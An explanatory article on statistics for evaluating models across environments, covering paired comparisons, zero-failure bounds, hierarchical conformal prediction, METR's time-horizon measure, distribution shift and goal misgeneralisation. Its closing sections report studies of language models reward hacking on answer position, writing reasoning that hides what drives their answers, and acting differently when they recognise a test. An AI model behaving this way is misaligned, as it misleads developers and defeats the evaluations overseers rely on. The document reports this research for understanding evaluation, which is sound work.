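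The company can compare two rules using far fewer hospitals than it would need to measure either rule's error, if it tests both at the same hospitals. Suppose each rule's error has a standard deviation of 0.08 between hospitals, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9 because both rules tend to make more errors at the same hospitals. With ten hospitals and many patients at each, the standard error of the difference is 0.011. If the company tested each rule at a separate group of ten, the standard error would be 0.036. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same kind of paired comparison for language models.

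### No failures in twenty hospitals

For the most-environments goal, the company counts hospitals where the tool fails, for example because its error exceeds 0.3. Suppose it finds no failures at n held-out hospitals. If the tool would fail at a share γ of all hospitals, the chance of this result is (1 − γ)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% whenever γ is above

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this. The bound holds for every Q.

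| Held-out hospitals, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure raises the number of hospitals needed for the 5% bound from 59 to 93. A small test can also miss failures entirely. If hospitals' errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.08, the tool fails at about 11% of hospitals, but a test at 20 hospitals will include no failures about one time in nine.

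These numbers are still much better than the guarantees from training. With a domain shattering dimension of 5 and all constants set to 1, the bound for min-max training was 24% after 1,000 training hospitals. Testing a rule on 11 held-out hospitals without a failure gives the same bound. The test needs fewer hospitals because it concerns one rule that the company fixed beforehand, whereas the training guarantee has to cover every rule the learner might have picked.

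The number of patients also matters, because the company has to recognise when the tool fails at a hospital. If the tool's true error at a hospital is 0.35, it has about a 1 in 6 chance of showing an error of 0.3 or less on 100 patients. With 1,000 patients, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

### Prediction intervals for a new hospital

Hospitals may also want to know how far to trust individual predictions, such as a prediction of how long a patient will stay. *Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into intervals that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. It works for any data distribution, provided the new patient is exchangeable with earlier ones. The model's error for the new patient is then equally likely to have any rank among the errors for all of them. A patient from a new hospital isn't exchangeable with earlier patients, because patients from the same hospital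 tend to resemble each other.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, adapted the method to grouped data. One of their solutions uses a single patient picked at random from each hospital, as in Garg and colleagues' argument about the average goal. This restores exchangeability but leaves most of the data unused. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower end of a 90% interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2, depending on which observations were selected. Dunn and colleagues therefore prefer to repeat the selection many times and combine the results.

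Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every observation. For 90% intervals, their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on some of the hospitals, and keep K others for calibration.
2. Predict the length of stay of every patient at the K calibration hospitals, and record the size of each error.
3. Give each calibration hospital a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its patients. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1), which stands for the new hospital, to an infinitely large error.
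4. Find the smallest number T such that errors up to T carry at least 90% of the weight. A new patient's interval is the model's prediction plus or minus T.

If the hospitals are exchangeable, and so are the patients within each one, the interval for a patient at a new hospital contains the true length of stay with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average over hospitals, so the intervals could still be wrong for most patients at a few hospitals.

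The infinite error makes the intervals wide when there are few hospitals. With nine calibration hospitals, the infinite error carries 10% of the weight, so T has to be the largest error observed at any of them. With eight, the observed errors carry less than 90% of the weight, and the interval is infinitely wide no matter how many patients each hospital has. With 99, T only has to cover about 91% of the observed errors.

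Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a target coverage of 80%. With 20 groups of two observations each, and half of the groups used for calibration, the intervals had an average width of 5.42 and contained the true value 85.5% of the time. With 100 groups of five, the average width was 3.84 and the coverage was 81.3%. Leaving out the infinite error would have reduced the widths to 4.36 and 3.69, so it accounts for more than half of the difference in width between the two settings. However, leaving it out also reduced coverage with 20 groups to 76.6%, which is below the target.

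Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, offer a guarantee closer to the most-environments goal. With a probability of, say, 95%, their intervals contain the true value for at least 90% of the patients at a new hospital. For each calibration hospital, they find the limit that the prediction errors for about 90% of its patients fall within, then make the intervals wide enough to cover that limit at nearly all the hospitals.

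This takes at least 19 calibration hospitals, while the zero-failure bound needs 59 for a 5% failure rate, because the two figures of 95% mean different things. A new hospital has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst of 20, but that chance is an average over all possible draws of the 20. The company has only one set of 19, and there is a 14% chance that none of them belongs to the worst tenth of all hospitals, in which case the intervals could fail at more than one customer in ten. The zero-failure bound limits, with 95% confidence, the failure rate of the specific tool the company is about to ship.

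Data from the new environment can make the intervals narrower. Duchi and colleagues use a limited amount of it to resize theirs. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a framework by Edgar Dobriban and Mengxin Yu that applies to a partly observed group, such as a hospital that has already supplied some diagnoses.

### Using the same hospitals again

Every hospital the company keeps for testing is one fewer for training, which is a serious loss if it has only ten. Leave-one-environment-out validation, which DomainBed used to choose settings, lets it use all ten for both. The average error at the ten left-out hospitals estimates how well a tool trained on nine works at a new one, so it usually slightly overstates the error of the final tool, which is trained on all ten. The ten results also depend on each other, since any two versions of the tool share eight of their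 nine training hospitals, so the variance formula is only approximate. In Duchi and colleagues' experiments, a leave-one-out version of their method tended to give smaller prediction sets when there were few training environments, while a single split worked better when there were many.

A held-out hospital gives a fair result only if its results don't influence the tool. Suppose the company trains 20 versions with different settings, all with a true average error of 0.20, and tests them at the same ten hospitals. If their measured errors were unrelated, the lowest would be about 0.15. With a correlation of 0.9 between versions, the lowest would be 0.185, which is still below the true error. Testing more patients at each hospital would barely reduce this gap, because it comes from the choice of hospitals. DomainBed's scores were similarly higher when researchers picked models by their accuracy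 on the test environment.

Selection also weakens the zero-failure bound. A version that fails at 14% of hospitals has a 5% chance of passing when tested at 20 hospitals. If the company tests 20 such versions and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of versions, but it then needs 40 hospitals instead of 20 to support the same bound.

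That is practical, but it works only if the company fixes the list of versions before the test. If it designs version 8 to do better where version 7 failed, it is choosing from all the versions it might have built after different results, and nobody can count those. The safest remedy is to set aside a final group of hospitals and test on it only once.

### Error bars for language models

In tests of language models, the environments are usually questions or tasks. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an imaginary, infinite population of questions. His variance formula is the same as the one for hospitals, with questions in place of hospitals and repeated answers in place of patients. If a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can reduce it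 by more than two thirds.

Questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. With N questions, scores sᵢ and an average score s̄,

(clustered error)² = (naive error)² + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

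where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive error, points | Clustered error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
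| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP is therefore only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The statistical methods are old. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for these calculations, evaluators mainly lacked a standard tool for applying them.

### METR's tasks as a sample

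METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of what AI agents can do, called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half of the time. The suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR explained in March 2026 that its confidence intervals come from a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimate varies.

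Extra attempts at the same tasks would add little precision. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it succeeds half of the time on the rest, then with six attempts per task, chance differences between attempts account for only about 8% of the variance in its average score, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

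Long tasks are especially scarce. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the estimate to about 7 hours. METR traced the drop mostly to the model's high scores on a few research-engineering tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

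METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% reliability. In a note on the measure's limitations, also from January, METR estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, close to the 299 given by the zero-failure bound.

The bootstrap shows how much the result would change if METR drew other task families from the same source, but METR's note on limitations describes the distribution behind the suite as "not super well-defined". METR also tends to build tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it doesn't produce a random sample of anyone's work.

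METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks without rigid selection criteria, and it believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. On the larger suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon was 55% higher, and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% lower. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas most real projects that last for months require collaboration. It also found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell between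 one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. A reader replied that the trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other datasets.

METR likewise defends the growth rate more than any single model's figure. This is reasonable if every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, say ten, because the doubling time is still right, but not if models improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

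*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of the problem. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

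More varied tasks make the suite more realistic, but they don't define the population it represents. To define one, METR would need a list like the regulator's register of hospitals, such as every task a company's engineers completed in a given month, so that it could draw tasks at random. The error bars would then have a clear meaning, but only for that company and month. They also wouldn't account for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

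## When new environments come from a different distribution

Suppose the company trains and tests its tool at hospitals drawn from Q, then sells it to hospitals drawn from another distribution, Q′. The training bounds, the prediction intervals for new hospitals and the zero-failure bound from held-out tests no longer apply, because they cover only further hospitals drawn from Q.

Suppose the tool fails at every small rural hospital and works everywhere else. Small rural hospitals make up 2% of Q but 40% of Q′. A test at 59 hospitals drawn from Q has a 30% chance of including none of them and therefore finding no failures. The company would then report with 95% confidence that the tool fails at no more than 5% of hospitals. This claim is true of Q, where the tool fails at 2% of hospitals, but the tool would fail at 40% of the company's actual customers.

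Testing on more held-out hospitals from Q would measure the 2% more precisely but would not reveal the 40%, because the results depend only on Q. To detect the change, the company needs data from the new hospitals. Unlabelled records can help. For example, if all the hospitals came from the same distribution, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that a new hospital's patients were older on average than those of all 19 training hospitals. But unlabelled records can't show that the same symptoms now mean something different.

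Some guarantees still hold in a weaker form. If no kind of hospital is more than twice as common in Q′ as in Q, a failure rate of at most 5% under Q becomes at most 10% under Q′. The limit on an ideal Bayesian predictor's extra log loss at each kind of hospital also still holds, however common that kind becomes. Both results require Q to give the new kinds of hospital some probability, and the company rarely knows how much.

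### A penalty for the difference

Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, extend the theory of meta-learning to two distributions over environments. One of their examples is a health app whose training users don't represent the population that will use it. They bound the average gap between the training loss and the loss on a new environment from Q′ after adaptation. If losses run from 0 to 1 and all the training data come from Q, the gap is at most the average over the training environments of

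√[(D + Iᵢ)/2],

plus a term for having few examples in the new environment. Iᵢ measures how much the learned bias depends on the data from environment i, and it should shrink as the number of environments grows. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the datasets that Q and Q′ produce, where one dataset contains all the examples from one environment. It doesn't shrink, so even with unlimited data the bound never falls below √(D/2).

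Suppose there are two kinds of hospital, equally common in training, but 80% of the company's customers are of one kind. D is then at most 0.22, so the penalty is at most 0.33. A direct calculation gives a similar bound of 0.3, because moving 30% of hospitals from one kind to the other can change the average error by at most that much. Recording more patients per hospital can increase D, because it becomes easier to tell which kind of hospital a dataset came from.

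The size of the penalty is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a shift is, because the divergence isn't symmetrical. If 10% of training hospitals are of a kind that the company will never sell to, D can be infinite, even though the average error can change by at most 0.1. (Jose and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.) But D is at most 0.11, and the penalty at most 0.23, if 10% of customers are of a kind that was missing from training.

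If the company also has a few hospitals from Q′, it can weight the two groups differently in training. Giving the old hospitals half the weight halves their contribution to the bound, including the penalty. But the other half then goes to only a few new hospitals, and the learner may overfit to them.

Jose and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces D with a sum over the training environments drawn from Q. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of an environment's probability under Q to its probability under Q′. The company can't calculate this sum without knowing both distributions, but it can still train by minimising the rest of the bound, because the sum doesn't depend on what the learner does. In the paper's experiments, this sometimes worked better than minimising the training loss when there were few environments with few examples each. But the method doesn't estimate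 how the distribution has changed, so the bound is more useful for explaining the harm a shift causes than for avoiding it.

### Preparing for several amounts of shift

An agent that learns to explore usually learns to look only where it found rewards in training. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) address this in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* by training several agents, each for a different amount of distribution shift.

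Their theory uses a simple model in which an agent searches at random until it finds a hidden goal and then returns to it in later episodes. Suppose a hospital robot has to find a trolley in one of 100 rooms, 10 near and 90 far, and can check one room per attempt. The robot does best if it checks each room with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the trolley is there, as in the guessing game with pictures of clothes. The table gives the average number of attempts the robot needs.

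| Share of far trolleys the robot prepared for | None are far | 10% are far | 90% are far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 164 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A robot that never needed the far rooms in training never checks them. One that prepared for a trolley in any room can find it wherever it is, but takes ten times as long as necessary when all trolleys are near. Ajay and colleagues show that, when far goals are rare in training, the extra time grows roughly with the square root of the mismatch between the expected and actual shift, whether the expected shift is too large or too small. Preparing for a series of closely spaced shift levels therefore keeps the extra time low, provided the agent can find the right level.

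Their algorithm, DiAMetR, works as follows:

1. Train an agent with memory on the training environments, using a version of RL².
2. Use the data it collects to train a model that can generate new environments, by inventing new reward functions or new dynamics.
3. For each shift level, train another agent against an adversary that favours environments where the agent adapts badly. The level limits how far the adversary's distribution may be from the training distribution.
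4. In use, treat the agents as slot machines. Try them in new environments, and choose those with higher returns more and more often.

If the shift only changes how often familiar environments occur, the adversary can reweight the training environments, much as Group DRO does. It doesn't need the generator for this.

The researchers tested DiAMetR on four simulated tasks: a four-legged robot walking to an unknown target, a simpler robot moving through wind, a robot arm locating an object, and another arm pushing a block to a target. DiAMetR matched or beat three other meta-learning algorithms on every distribution they tried, including the original one. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than the others'. Choosing among the agents during use also worked better than committing to a medium or high shift level beforehand.

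Every method could use 250 trials from the new distribution, which made the comparison fair in one important respect. DiAMetR used them to choose an agent, while the others used them for further training. Running 250 trials is easy with a simulated robot, but a company can hardly try its tool at 250 rural hospitals before the tool works. The shifts were also simple, with targets farther away or stronger wind. A generator trained on targets at several distances can plausibly produce one slightly farther away, but it is much less likely to produce a new kind of obstacle.

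### No assumed relation between old and new

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues make no assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones, so an adversary may choose them all. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool that learns from research hospitals with plenty of data and must then work for rural populations with very little data.

No method can guarantee a low error in this setting. If all the training hospitals are identical and the rural one is different, their data may contain no information about it. Dwork and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the rules whose error is at most a threshold β at every training hospital. On any new hospital, the learner's error may exceed that of the *worst* of these rules by at most a small amount ε.

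Suppose β is 0.2 and there are three rules, with these invented errors:

| Rule | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses symptoms | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Uses the referring doctor | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Uses the scanner model | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Hospital 3 eliminates the rule that uses the scanner model. The other two rules remain, so the guarantee for the rural hospital is an error of 0.35 + ε. The learner is compared with the worse of the two because the data from the three training hospitals give no reason to prefer symptoms to referrals. If anything, they favour referrals, which is the wrong choice for the rural hospital. More records from these hospitals would not eliminate the referral rule, but a fourth training hospital where referrals predicted badly would, and the guarantee would then fall to 0.12 + ε.

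Any surviving rule meets the goal, so the remaining problem is to find one from a finite number of patients. Dwork and colleagues assume that some rule in the class has an error of at most α, which is below β, at every training hospital. It need not work at the new one. For k training hospitals and a class of VC dimension d, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is of order

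kd · β/(β − α)²,

if we ignore logarithms and the small term for the confidence level. In the *relaxed* version, a rule survives if it fails at no more than a share γ of the training hospitals, and the number falls to order

(d/γ) · β/(β − α)².

This doesn't depend on k. With k = 1,000, d = 100, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the strict version takes about 2 million examples, while the relaxed version with γ = 5% takes about 40,000. (These figures set all constants to 1.)

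The strict version requires many examples because a rule may fail at just one hospital. In the hardest cases that Dwork and colleagues construct, every hospital has its own large group of rules that fail there and nowhere else. Data from one hospital then can't eliminate the rules that fail at another, so the learner needs many examples from each of the 1,000 hospitals. It may have to find the single rule that works at all of them, because the new hospital can be one where every other rule does no better than guessing. A learner that only has to do well at the k known hospitals needs on the order of k + d examples for fixed accuracy.

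The relaxed version can ignore rare failures. A rule that fails at more than 5% of hospitals will usually fail at at least one of a few dozen hospitals chosen at random. One of the paper's algorithms repeatedly picks a random hospital, draws a small batch of its patients, and notes which rules make too many mistakes on that batch. It then returns the rule that made too many mistakes on the fewest batches.

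But the relaxed version lets more rules survive, and the worst of them may be worse at the new hospital. Dwork and colleagues recommend it to people who are optimistic that a few training hospitals can be disregarded, for instance because their data may be anomalous. That optimism could be misplaced for a company that plans to sell to rural hospitals. If only 1% of its training hospitals are rural, the relaxed version may ignore the hospitals that most resemble its customers.

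### A few labelled patients from the new hospital

Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a small sample from the rural hospital, such as fifty confirmed diagnoses, doesn't reduce the amount of data needed from the other hospitals by more than a constant factor. This holds until the rural hospital supplies about d/ε² labelled patients, which is enough for the learner to do without the other hospitals. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 patients.

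The reason is that the hard cases contain an enormous number of candidate rules. When labels at the new hospital are noisy, a good rule and one that is worse by ε give almost the same results on a single patient. Each patient therefore provides very little information about which rule is good, and fifty patients aren't enough to identify a good one among so many.

Local data can still help in practice. If the training hospitals have already reduced the candidates to the symptom rule and the referral rule, fifty rural patients will usually be enough to choose between them, because the symptom rule would make about 6 mistakes and the referral rule about 17. The theorem covers classes where the training hospitals haven't yet narrowed the choice, and it rules out a general method of replacing their data with a small local sample.

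### What carries over to independent draws

The relaxed version is also useful if the hospitals are independent draws from one distribution, because it needs far fewer patients. Min-max training, as analysed earlier, estimates the error of every rule at every hospital. With the numbers above, estimating those errors to within 0.05 takes about 40,000 patients at each of 1,000 hospitals, or 40 million in total. The relaxed version needs about 40,000 in total, an average of 40 per hospital.

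The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of hospitals, which still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension. Dwork and colleagues compare it only with the existing analysis of min-max training, so a better analysis of min-max training, or a version that needs fewer labels, might close part of the gap.

### Right skills, wrong goal

A shift can also leave an agent acting competently but appearing to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, so it gets a low reward in the new environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this *goal misgeneralisation* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

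The main experiment used CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right end of the level. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The score alone can hide this failure. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.1% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins only because they were in its path. The 100,000 training levels didn't prevent the problem because none of them separated the coin from the end of the level. A million more levels of the same kind wouldn't have prevented it either, and the agent would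 have scored very well on held-out levels of that kind.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. With 2% of levels randomised, if an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of those levels, it misses the reward in less than 1% of all training levels. Training was evidently sensitive to that small loss, which could easily go undetected in a held-out test of a few hundred levels.

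The training levels don't have to cover every position either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout it. But Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the area where the cheese could be. The mouse kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large, so there's no general rule that 2% is enough.

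Some ambiguities are hard to foresee. In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it didn't need that many.

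Minimax-regret training, which Dennis and colleagues used to generate mazes, is a possible remedy. An adversary that searches for high regret has an incentive to build levels where the coin is far from the end of the level, if the simulator allows it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this approach. It also examines why policies failed, and reports that low-scoring policies were generally still capable enough to pursue the wrong goal. This matters because an agent that merely gets stuck needs a different remedy.

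### Language models that learn the position of the answer

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent for language models. The researchers rewarded models for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but the correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to favour that position. The change in behaviour also appeared on kinds of data not used in training.

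A model that always answers A would get every question right on a held-out set with the same flaw, and about a quarter right if someone shuffled the four options. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when all the examples in a prompt had A as the answer, models wrote plausible arguments for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. The 2026 experiment produced a similar mismatch between reasoning and answer through training instead of the prompt.

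Shuffling the options fixes this flaw because the reward is correct, but it wouldn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two problems and gives an example of the second, in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at answering correctly. More varied environments would not have helped, since the systems were learning what the feedback rewarded.

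### Models that recognise a test

A held-out test assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. This assumption fails if test and use differ in some feature that the system can detect and that affects its behavior. A diagnostic rule would have this problem if test records carried a special code. A language model can detect subtler signs, such as an unusually tidy task or an invented company name.

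In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell whether conversations and records of agents' work came from tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Spotting a test doesn't prove that a model acts on it, but in the same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that more capable systems could produce outputs that systematically deceive their developers and oversight mechanisms.

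For such a model, tests and real use are different distributions, even if each test task copies a real one except for a small sign that it is a test. If 299 tests produce no failures, the failure rate in tests is probably below 1%, but the rate in real use could be anything. Developers can reduce the difference by drawing test tasks from records of real use and removing signs that they are tests, then check whether the model can still distinguish the two. If it has no way to do so, its behaviour can't depend on the difference.
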